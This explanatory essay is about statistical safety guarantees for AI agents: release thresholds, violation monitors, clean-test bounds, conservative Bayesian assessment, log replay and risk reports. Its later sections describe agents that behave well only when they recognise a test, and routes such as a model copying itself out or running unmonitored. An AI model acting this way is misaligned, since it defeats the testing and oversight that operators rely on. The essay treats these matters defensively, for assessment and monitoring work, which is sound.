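Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that runs and continually updates its own language model. The hospital has agreed that at most 5 per cent of the answers it releases will fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. A guarantee about the long-run average would allow a bad first month, and one about the average across many hospitals would allow one bad hospital. The limit applies only to released answers. If the model produces 100 answers and the hospital releases 40, of which four fail, the failure rate is 10 per cent, even though the released failures make up only 4 per cent of all answers.

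The system releases an answer if its confidence is above a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, it tracks the wealth of a hypothetical gambler who bets that releasing answers at that threshold is safe. It certifies a threshold when that gambler's wealth is high. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing if no threshold is certified.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, after every round, the failure rate among the N answers released so far is at most the agreed limit plus two error terms. The first accounts for changes in which thresholds are safe. The second shrinks roughly like 1/√N, so it is about a tenth as large after 10,000 releases as after 100. Early on it can be larger than the 5 per cent limit, so the theorem doesn't quite prove what the hospital promised.

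The proof requires the system to fix the model and its confidence scores before each round. More permissive thresholds must never have lower failure rates than stricter ones, and the set of safe thresholds must change only slowly. The check has to be deterministic, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the check misses. If the result of the check is available before release, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails.

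None of the system's 480 streams exceeded its limit in replays of eight medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical benchmarks. The same was true of 100 streams from models that kept learning and 160 streams that the experimenters reordered to make the task harder. Five other online methods, including two designed to control the long-run average, exceeded the limit in every replication of the main comparison.

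In that comparison the system released 53 per cent of answers on average. But on the reordered data it released nothing in 9 of 16 settings, although according to the abstract it released answers in every setting tested. Withholding every answer keeps the failure rate at zero but leaves the hospital without a working assistant.

### When conditions change without notice

The monitor for the violation rate reacts slowly to changes late in a run. While the agent keeps to its claimed rate of 0.001, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.0067 per episode. After 100 days at 10,000 episodes a day, the score is close to e^(−6738). If the rate then rises to 0.01, the monitor takes about 48 days to raise the alarm, and the agent commits about 4,800 violations in that time.

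An operator can fix this by dividing the starting stake among endlessly many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each episode. If the gambler who starts at episode k gets a share of 1/[k(k+1)], the stakes add up to 1, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is still at most 1 per cent. After the same change on day 100, the alarm now takes about 2,300 episodes and 23 violations. The operator could instead reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly however long it has been running, but over an endless run it will almost surely raise a false alarm.

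*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in agents that store the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it as a quick answer. The stored answer can become wrong when the facts change. Many systems add a point when a stored answer succeeds and subtract one when it fails. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, successes still outnumber failures, so the score keeps growing. One such counter has at least an 89 per cent chance of never dropping the outdated answer. At these rates, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. In an experiment with 156 outdated answers, ordinary counters left about half in use at the end, while a rule that used likelihood ratios left 2 per cent.

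The agent must also decide when to start trusting a stored answer. Zhou and colleagues call a rule δ-safe if, in every period between changes, the chance of newly trusting a bad answer is at most δ. If someone announces every change, the agent can discard its old evidence and start a new test, and Ville's inequality guarantees that this rule is δ-safe. With δ at 5 per cent, their restarted test trusted no bad answers in 5,779 periods.

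This guarantee is often impossible when changes in the facts are not announced. Suppose a stored answer counts as bad if it is right at most half the time, and the agent will trust the answer after one more successful check. If the facts have just changed and made the answer bad, the agent's record doesn't show it. The answer can still pass the next check with probability one half, and the agent will then trust it.

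Let r be the highest success rate that still counts as bad, and let a be the probability that a period contains at least one check. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a × r is greater than δ, no deterministic rule that uses only the results of these checks can be δ-safe, unless it never trusts anything. When r is one half and δ is 5 per cent, this applies to any stored answer that the agent checks more than once every nine periods on average.

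The danger is that evidence gathered before an answer becomes useless can lead the agent to trust it afterwards. In a simulation with δ at 5 per cent, an answer was useful for 60 trial runs and then became useless. When the agent had not trusted the answer before the change, it came to trust it afterwards 11 per cent of the time. This rose to 23 per cent when the answer had been useful for 120 runs.

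A weaker guarantee is still possible without announcements. The agent can restart its test whenever its detector signals a possible change, using a smaller share of the error budget each time. The 5 per cent limit then holds for decisions based entirely on evidence from after the latest change, but the agent can't tell which decisions those are.

Even with announcements, the limit applies to each period separately, so the chance of trusting at least one bad answer can grow as the facts keep changing.

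## What testing can show about an unbounded run

A runtime monitor gathers evidence while an agent works, but an operator has to use a finite number of tests to decide whether to deploy the agent. For a safety requirement, the best possible result is that no test episode contained a violation.

### The rule of three

If every episode carries the same independent risk p of a violation, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n clean episodes, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a risk of at most one in a million, they need about three million clean episodes, or 300 days of testing at 10,000 episodes a day. If one violation occurs, the test has to cover about 4.7 million episodes to support the same claim.

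The 95 per cent means that an agent with a risk above one in a million would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that a particular agent's risk is below one in a million also depends on how plausible such a low risk was before the test.

This claim guarantees a low cumulative risk only for a short period of operation. If the agent service has a risk of exactly one in a million per episode, it satisfies the claim but still has a 1 per cent chance of a violation each day. So 300 days of clean testing justify claiming a cumulative risk of at most 1 per cent for only one day. To justify the same claim for a year, engineers would need 300 years of clean testing, or one year with 300 copies of the agent. No number of clean episodes is enough for an endless run, because the test can't exclude a constant risk per episode far below 3/n.

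### Why some weight must go to zero

Engineers can calculate the probability that an agent never commits a violation by giving each possible risk a prior weight and updating the weights by Bayes' rule. Any constant risk above zero almost surely leads to a violation eventually, so this probability equals the weight on a risk of exactly zero.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a prior spread evenly over all risks from zero to one, which gives a risk of exactly zero no probability. After n clean episodes, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Three million clean episodes give about an even chance of another three million, and the chance tends to zero as m grows. More evidence can't change this, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever happens, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains.

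*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative that gives an endless clean record a positive probability. It corresponds to putting half the weight on a risk of zero and spreading the other half evenly. After n clean episodes, the chance of a violation in the next one is 1/(n + 2)², a formula that also appears in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*. These chances have a finite sum, and they match the earlier example of an agent with risk 1/k² from step 2. The probability of an endless clean run starts at 1/2 and rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n clean episodes. Laplace's rule gives that same probability to only the next episode being clean.

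The alternative is a risk that shrinks summably over time, but engineers need a reason to expect this that clean early episodes can't supply.

### A worked example

Suppose engineers give a weight of 0.3 to the agent being flawless and 0.7 to a constant risk of one in a million. A flawless agent always passes a test of three million episodes, while the other passes with probability e^(−3), or about 0.05. After a clean test, the weight on "flawless" is

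0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

The chance that the next m episodes are also clean is about 0.90 + 0.10 × e^(−m/1,000,000), which falls towards 0.90 as m grows.

This result depends heavily on the alternative. If the 0.7 had been placed on a risk of one in a hundred million, an imperfect agent would pass the test 97 per cent of the time. Passing would then raise the probability that the agent is flawless, and with it the probability of an endless clean run, only from 0.30 to 0.31.

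### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can rarely justify a complete set of prior weights. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, then finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with them would give.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this method when the assessor states only the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults. They prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. That rate can't be very high, because the clean record would have ruled it out, or very low, because it would then add little risk of future failure. In the worked example, the worst rate for predicting another three million episodes is about one failure in 2.9 million episodes.

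The table compares the two calculations after three million clean episodes, with a prior weight of 0.3 on a flawless agent in both.

| Future operation at 10,000 episodes a day | Chance of no violation if the alternative is one in a million | Worst case over all alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 100 days | 93% | 86% |
| 300 days | 90% | 71% |
| Endless | 90% | 30% |

In the worst case, the clean record greatly raises confidence in the next day but adds none in the endless run. Strigini and Povyakalo find the same pattern with higher prior weights. A prior of 0.5 gives more than an 80 per cent chance of surviving a further period as long as the record, and a prior of 0.9 gives more than 95 per cent. As the period grows, each chance falls back to its prior. They also warn that the worst prior for one claim can be optimistic for another, so the assessor has to repeat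 the calculation for each.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this reasoning to explain how regulators certify aircraft software. One type of aircraft might make between a hundred million and a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might cover only about a thousand. If the software has a fault, a thousand flights are too few to limit the risk over the fleet's lifetime. Regulators can instead ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and use the failure-free record from that period to support the next six months with a larger fleet. An agent's operator could do the same. Approval in stages gives the operator chances to stop the agent, but if the agent runs indefinitely, its chance of never committing a violation is still the probability that it was flawless at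 the start.

The probability that software is fault-free needs separate evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a history of similar products without known faults, or checks known to catch nearly all faults, though neither gives certainty. Freedom from faults is most plausible for simple software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, assume that a driverless car's software can't be fault-free because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same reasoning applies to an agent built on a language model, but a small program that blocks a forbidden action might reasonably be given some probability of being fault-free.

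### Records that contain failures

A single failure proves that a system isn't fault-free. If the assessor has stated nothing else about the failure rate, the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation then drops to zero, however many successes were recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to keep a useful bound by also stating how likely the rate is to lie in each of several ranges.

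In one example, a safety system must have a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, the system must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor specifies only how much probability this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires 46,861. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, and with two failures to 13,855 and 75,760. If the ranges are too coarse, no number of failure-free demands after a failure is enough to reach the target.

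Engineers often restart the count from zero after repairing a fault. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. After a failure on the hundredth demand, a fresh start under the equal-weights prior would require another 4,602 clean demands, while keeping the record would require 9,129.

Even the stricter rule supports conclusions about only a limited period, because after any failure, the worst-case chance of running without another failure falls to zero as the period grows.

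### Doubts about independent tests

All these calculations assume that test results are independent. They can be correlated if, for example, the test cases are all easy or the program that checks the results misses the same kind of failure every time. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao let the assessor give some weight to positive correlation between tests. In their first example, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it meets a target of at most one in 10,000. If the tests are certainly independent, clean results raise confidence that the target is met towards 100 per cent. With any weight on positive correlation, the worst-case confidence eventually falls as clean tests accumulate. This is because even a very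 low failure rate would have produced a failure by then if the tests were independent, whereas a perfectly correlated system with a rate just above the target would still have produced none.

The confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might be flawless. With a weight of θ on a flawless system and φ on positive correlation, the confidence tends to about θ/(θ + φ). For example, weights of θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1 give a limit of 87.5 per cent, and no number of clean tests can raise the confidence above that.

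A small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the guarantee they support. For a system that can't be fault-free, 100,000 independent tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 4.7 in 100,000 with 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor gives a weight of 0.35 per cent to the possibility that results are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher. A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then grow towards 100 per cent, but only after far more testing.

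### Clean sheets for dangerous tasks

Engineers also test whether an agent *can* do something dangerous, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Because complete successes may be too rare to observe, engineers divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If the agent fails every time, the tests have found no sign of the ability.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* examines how many attempts such a result covers. In a published 2024 evaluation of two Gemini models, each model failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Let p₁ to p₄ be a model's chances of passing each milestone in one attempt. The paper considers every combination of these chances that would give forty failures a probability of at least 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 97.5 per cent confidence. The product p₁p₂p₃p₄ reaches its maximum of about 0.00006 when all four chances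 are about 8.8 per cent.

If failures reset progress, the agent needs a streak of four successes, which can end at B − 3 places in B attempts. By the union bound,

P(task completed within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄.

This stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that also accounts for the attempts used up in failed streaks raises that limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, anywhere in the run. The number of ways to choose four positions among B attempts grows much faster than B − 3. If each attempt has an 8.8 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least four successes is about 0.8 per cent in ten attempts and 1.2 per cent in eleven. The same clean test record therefore keeps the bound below 1 per cent for only ten attempts. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts a day would make ten in less than 90 seconds,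 compared with about 24 minutes for 169.

Engineers can cover more attempts by testing more. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at four milestones, they need about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures reset progress and 16 million if they don't. Both numbers grow with the number of attempts to be covered, so no finite number of failed test attempts can cover an endless series.

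These figures depend on what the paper calls the *transport assumption*. After any history in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than its chance from the prepared test state. The tests don't check this. It could fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared state lacks something useful that the agent would have found by itself. The limit must hold after every history, not just on average. Suppose that in 1 per cent of deployments every attempt succeeds, and in the rest every attempt fails. Each milestone then has a 1 per cent chance of success on a first attempt, but the chance of passing two in a row is also 1 per cent, not one in 10,000. The paper also cites findings that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

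### Changes in the agent and its users

The rule of three also assumes that the agent stays the same. If an operator installs a new model every month, each version gets at most 300,000 episodes at 10,000 a day. Even if a version runs all month without a failure, the operator can only bound its risk at one in 100,000. To reach one in a million for the version in use, the operator would have to rely on evidence from earlier versions. The combined record of ten versions can put an upper bound on their average risk, but the eleventh may be worse.

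A change in users can have the same effect. Suppose one request in a thousand is a type that causes a violation one time in 2,000, and all others are harmless. The overall risk is one in two million per request. If that type grows to a tenth of all requests, the overall risk becomes 100 times higher, and the service averages a violation every two days.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence from one setting to another. In its example, a driverless car that has operated in winter now has to operate in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer runs, the worst-case confidence that the car meets its target, a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter runs raises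 it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer runs would. Further winter runs add very little, because they can't show whether summer is more dangerous. The method assumes that the car hasn't changed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Reusing an agent's logs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study changes to AI agents directly. One of their examples is a gate that blocks any action a monitoring model considers too risky. Engineers can replay the old log and find the first point in each episode where the gate would have acted:

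- If it would never have acted, the logged outcome still holds.
- If it would have ended the episode, the harm is whatever had already happened, provided that stopping does no harm itself.
- If it would have refused the action and let the agent try again, the log doesn't contain what would have happened next. Engineers have to find similar cases, rerun the episode from a saved state or allow for both the best and the worst outcome.

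This assumes that everything the change leaves in place, including the model, the tools and the users, behaves as before, and that the agent does not act differently because it knows about the change.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 7,200 logged episodes of an agent working on a computer in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking a declared policy. Their decision rule allowed harm in at most 25 per cent of episodes. The log alone showed only that the harm rate was between 24.4 and 34.5 per cent under one gate and between 10.0 and 45.1 per cent under a stricter gate, so they could approve neither. Rerunning the blocked episodes from saved states gave estimates of 27.9 and 15.8 per cent, close to the 28.8 and 16.5 per cent in live runs. They could then reject the first gate and approve the second, using 15 per cent of the agent calls needed to test both gates live. These harm rates are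 very high, and showing a rate of one in a million would take far more episodes.

The log also has to contain enough detail. For a gate that ends episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4 per cent when the log recorded the step at which harm occurred, but at most 15.9 per cent when it didn't, because they couldn't tell whether the gate would have acted soon enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar problem in driverless cars. If a log doesn't show whether a failed safety check missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

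When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged episodes, the original model reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none. They therefore couldn't use the old log to estimate the new model's risk, and would have needed similar logged cases or new runs from the first step.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent's surroundings can affect its behaviour in ways that a test misses. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent continued work that another had begun. The second agent did harm in 17.8 per cent of episodes when tested in a clean workspace, but in 11.5 per cent when it took over from the first. Tests from saved copies of the handover gave almost the same rate as the live runs. Here the clean test overstated the risk, but a test that leaves out something dangerous would understate it.

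Telling the agent about a gate also changed its behavior. It gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than Zhao and colleagues had predicted from logs of runs where it didn't know about the gate. They conclude that test results apply to a deployment only if its signs of oversight also appeared in the tests.

More tests of the same kind can't rule out an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose that in the worked example the engineers move 0.05 of the weight from the one-in-a-million risk to such an agent. It passes every test, just as a flawless agent does. After three million clean test episodes, its weight has risen from 0.05 to 0.13, because the one-in-a-million risk has lost most of its weight. With endless clean testing it would approach 0.14. To lower it, the engineers need evidence from deployment itself or from conditions that the agent can't distinguish from deployment.

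## Choosing a guarantee for an AI agent

Tests can support a claim about an agent's next day or next quarter, but someone still has to decide which claim to make. Suppose the agent service handles customers' payments and files. It could charge a customer twice or delete the only copy of a document. Only the double charge can be reversed, so the two mistakes call for different guarantees.

### Six questions about the agent

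The choice depends mainly on the answers to these questions:

- Can anyone undo the violation?
- How much work do all copies of the agent do together?
- Will the agent and its surroundings stay the same?
- Could one cause produce many violations at once?
- Is anyone trying to provoke a violation?
- Can someone stop the agent in time?

Engineers can sometimes make a violation reversible. Suppose the agent deletes a wrong file in one episode in a million, the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, and staff overlook one wrong deletion in 10,000 during that time. The chance of a permanent loss is then one in ten billion per episode, or about 0.009 per cent in a quarter of a year. This works only if the agent can't permanently erase the deleted files itself.

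Losing a file is equally bad for a customer whichever copy of the agent deleted it, so the operator has to consider the risk from all copies together. If each of a hundred copies has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of destroying a file in a quarter, the chance that at least one does is 9.5 per cent. If the copies share a flaw that makes them all fail together, that chance is only 0.1 per cent, but a hundred files disappear at once. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so the operator also needs a limit on how much can go wrong at one time, as with the fleet of purchasing agents.

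Safeguards can share a cause of failure too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering. The agent service would take 36 years to handle 133 million episodes. A filter's error rate on a single exchange doesn't measure the risk when the filter isn't running.

A failure that is rare in ordinary use can become common when an attacker chooses the requests. If one request in a million has a wording that makes the agent delete a file, ordinary customers will rarely send one, but an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time. A guarantee against attackers has to hold for every request, or at least for every request an attacker could find.

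The ability to stop an agent matters most when harm builds up gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can halt the output of a model in research within 35 seconds of an order. The agent service gets through about four episodes in that time, so such a system would quickly end a series of double charges, but it would not restore a deleted file. Operators may also lack the authority to stop everything involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents within one organisation's control, agents from several organisations that follow shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A company can switch off its own purchasing agent, but it can't cancel an order that a supplier's agent has already passed on to a third firm.

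If the agent or its surroundings change often, the guarantee should cover a short period, ideally one that ends before the next major change.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

A limit on the number or rate of errors works well when the errors are recoverable. If the agent service made one 50-dollar double charge per million episodes, it would refund about 180 dollars a year, and preventing the last few errors could easily cost more. But an error is recoverable only if someone notices it and can still afford the repair. A customer who never checks the bill won't get a refund, and a thousand double charges in one afternoon could empty a small firm's account. The operator can treat unnoticed errors as irreversible and also cap errors per customer and per hour. With those additions, a rate limit is the right choice for most of what an office agent does.

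Irreversible harm needs a ceiling on cumulative risk for the whole fleet over a stated period. Failure-free operation alone can't practically show that an agent meets a low ceiling. By the rule of three, demonstrating a risk of 0.1 per cent per quarter this way would take about 3,000 quarters, or 750 years. Operators can instead estimate the risk in parts. In the archive example, engineers can measure how often the agent deletes wrong files and how often staff overlook a planted error, and multiply the two rates if they have reason to think the failures are independent. It is still hard to show that an agent meets the ceiling when no second safeguard exists. An archive can't help once an agent has emailed a secret to a stranger, so if engineers can't bound the risk of that email, the agent shouldn't be able to send it.

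Blocking an action outright suits the few cases where engineers can say exactly what must not happen. But an agent may reach the same result another way. If it can't use the delete command, it may overwrite the file with a blank one or discard the key that decrypts it. Blocking the effect instead of the command addresses this problem, for example with storage that keeps every earlier version whatever the agent writes. This still leaves the routes nobody thought of, but unlike any rate limit, it works equally well against careless and malicious requests.

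A limit guarantee alone suits none of these cases, because it allows any number of violations first. But it complements a rate limit well for a learning agent that makes recoverable errors. For example, if the agent has learned a wrong refund rule and stops trying alternatives, a rate limit bounds how often the rule may do damage, but only something like a limit guarantee implies that the agent will eventually drop it.

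### Four guarantees for the agent service

The operator could offer these guarantees:

- *Limit*: with probability one, the agent eventually stops charging customers twice.
- *Rate*: whatever has happened so far, each episode has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a double charge.
- *Ceiling*: in each quarter, given a clean record until then, the chance that any copy of the agent permanently destroys a customer's file is at most 0.1 per cent.
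- *Block*: no action available to the agent can remove the last copy of a file, if the engineers' model of the storage system is correct.

The table shows what each one lets the operator tell a customer.

| Guarantee | After a day | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Nothing about double charges so far | The same | The same |
| Rate | At most a 1% chance of any double charge | At most 3.65 expected, and a 99% chance of nine or fewer | At most 36.5 expected, and a 99% chance of 51 or fewer |
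| Ceiling | At most a 0.1% chance of a lost file | At most 0.4% | At most 3.9% |
| Block | No lost file, if the model is right | The same, if the model is still right | The same, if the model is still right |

The block's probability-one guarantee depends on the model staying correct, which becomes less likely with time. In the earlier example of monthly software updates, the model had an 11 per cent chance of becoming wrong within ten years. Over a decade, the block can therefore leave more doubt than a ceiling that allows a 3.9 per cent risk, even though the block looks strongest because it has no number attached. An operator who relies on the block has to check the model again after every update.

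The ceiling is much stricter than the rate. For a single copy of the service, a ceiling of 0.1 per cent per quarter allows about one lost file in a billion episodes. If the agent destroyed files at the rate allowed for double charges, the risk of losing a file in a quarter would be 60 per cent.

### What renewal buys

Risk adds up over time even if a 0.1 per cent ceiling is renewed every quarter. Ten years contain 40 quarters, and the chance of getting through all of them is at least 0.999^40, or 96.1 per cent. An agent that uses its whole allowance each quarter therefore has a ten-year risk of 3.9 per cent. A customer who stays for ten years faces that total risk, even if each quarter's certificate is correct.

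Renewal gives the operator new evidence and a chance to act on it. The value of this depends on the source of the risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, and a flawed agent has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a file each quarter. The risk of losing a file in the first quarter is 0.1 per cent. If nobody looks for the flaw, the risk over ten years is about 1 per cent. If a review at the end of each quarter has an even chance of finding the flaw, and the operator then withdraws the agent, the risk over the whole run is 0.18 per cent.

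If the 0.1 per cent comes instead from independent accidents, such as two disks failing together, there is nothing to find in the reviews and the ten-year total is still 3.9 per cent. To reduce that total, the operator would have to lower the ceiling, perhaps by adding disks. If the ceiling starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by a tenth each quarter, the quarterly ceilings add up to 1 per cent over an endless run.

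A fixed period also makes stopping the default, because when a guarantee for one quarter expires, the operator needs new evidence to keep running the agent. If the guarantee has no end date, the agent keeps running unless someone produces evidence that it should stop.

### Units in aviation and industrial safety

Engineers in older fields have had to choose units for similar guarantees. Aviation regulators require that any failure condition that could destroy a large aircraft have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the origin of this figure in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on certifying aircraft systems. Serious accidents with operational or airframe causes had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new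 designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of about one in a billion per hour.

This reverses the union bound by dividing a total among the conditions, which is why the regulators' limit for one condition sounds safer than the limit for the aircraft. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours over its lifetime, a single condition at the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of ever occurring, while all hundred together would cause ten accidents on average.

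Flight hours are a convenient unit because exposure grows with time in the air, and a regulator can compare fleets of different sizes. But whether a fault meets an hourly limit can depend on the length of the flight. If a fault at landing has a five-in-a-billion chance of destroying the aircraft, it exceeds the limit on one-hour flights. It meets the limit on ten-hour flights, where the risk averages half a billionth per hour, even though each landing is just as dangerous. This problem is worse for AI agents because their speed changes. Doubling an agent's speed doubles its risk per hour but leaves its risk per episode unchanged.

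Besides the numerical limit, the European aviation rules require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Regulators don't ask for a failure probability for the software. They rely on DO-178C, a standard that prescribes stricter development and checking for software whose errors could do more damage. DO-178C takes this approach because the methods available for predicting software reliability were not trusted. An AI agent is software, so aviation offers no precedent for certifying one at a billionth per hour.

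IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sets two kinds of limit on failure. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, it limits the average probability of failure on demand. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. At the third of its four levels of strictness, the limits are one failure per 1,000 demands and one dangerous failure per ten million hours, respectively.

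The division exists because a broken shutdown system does no harm until someone needs it. Its contribution to the yearly risk is the number of demands per year multiplied by the chance that it fails to respond. A car's brake controller gets its next demand within minutes of breaking, so the accident rate depends on how often it breaks, and counting demands adds little. The two limits nearly agree at one demand a year, since a year has 8,760 hours.

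Developers often describe an agent's safeguards by the share of bad actions they catch, which is a rate per attempt. If a gate stops 99.9 per cent of wrongful deletions and the agent attempts one a year, the operator can expect to lose one file every thousand years. At ten attempts a day, the same gate lets through nearly four a year. The percentage is therefore of little use unless the operator also knows how often the gate has to act, which an attacker can increase at will.

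### Agents that drift towards a violation

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) measured how AI agents approach a violation within a task. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to an outsider. Each action can look acceptable by itself, but together they leak data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's model records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that reaches "violated" stays there, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Mathematicians call such a state *absorbing*. Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other level in one step.

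The data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated risk within the next five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

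One guarantee for all four types of task would be either far too loose for debugging or impossible to meet for communication. But the 100 per cent figure for communication is less alarming than it looks, because once an agent has accessed sensitive data, the rules count anything it sends over the network and can't take back as a violation, whatever the message contains. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of these agents may have removed the sensitive parts first.

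Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent left unsupervised forever will eventually commit a violation, with probability one. They derive this from their model's assumption that access to data and tools can only accumulate, but the result also requires a chance of violation that never disappears. Otherwise, an agent could stay at the critical level forever. They estimated this chance at 7 per cent per step from the critical level. At the estimated rates, an agent that starts out safe takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, while the recorded runs lasted 8.3 steps on average. They say that the endless case needs careful reading, because in practice agents finish their tasks and stop.

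An operator can avoid this outcome by removing the agent's network tool. Both rules that define a violation require the agent to have used the network, so without the tool, the probability of ever reaching a violation, as the model defines it, falls from one to zero. If the task needs the network, the operator can clear the agent's memory and access between tasks, so that each task starts from the safe level. An agent with lasting memory and open access would be much closer to the case of an agent acting indefinitely.

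Dhodapkar and Pishori used the estimates to build a monitor that raises an alarm when a violation within the next few steps becomes too likely. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 clean runs. It did much better than a language model that judged the latest action along with the three before it, which caught 58 per cent of violations and raised false alarms in 47 per cent of clean runs. The monitor's early warnings also give an operator a chance to prevent harm. But if an operator had stopped every run that the monitor flagged, two of the 72 would still have ended in a violation. With the same mixture of tasks, the agent service would have about 280 such runs a day. The monitor can help an operator meet a rate limit, but preventing irreversible harm requires additional safeguards.

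### What AI developers now claim

Anthropic publishes regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the models it had by 15 July. The claims concern particular models in use at a particular time, and Anthropic describes their likelihood in words. For example, it considers severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", where misalignment means aims or behaviour that the developers didn't intend.

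Choosing a guarantee this way requires separating reversible threats from irreversible ones, as Anthropic does. For most reversible threats from use inside the company, it argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make several harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors can see them, and that staff would detect at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they miss all ten of ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. The argument is much weaker when one attempt is enough, since half of such attempts would succeed at that detection rate. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible threats. It considers the most likely routes to be a model copying itself out of the company and a model continuing to run unmonitored inside it, and it judges that staff would probably prevent catastrophe in either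 case.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

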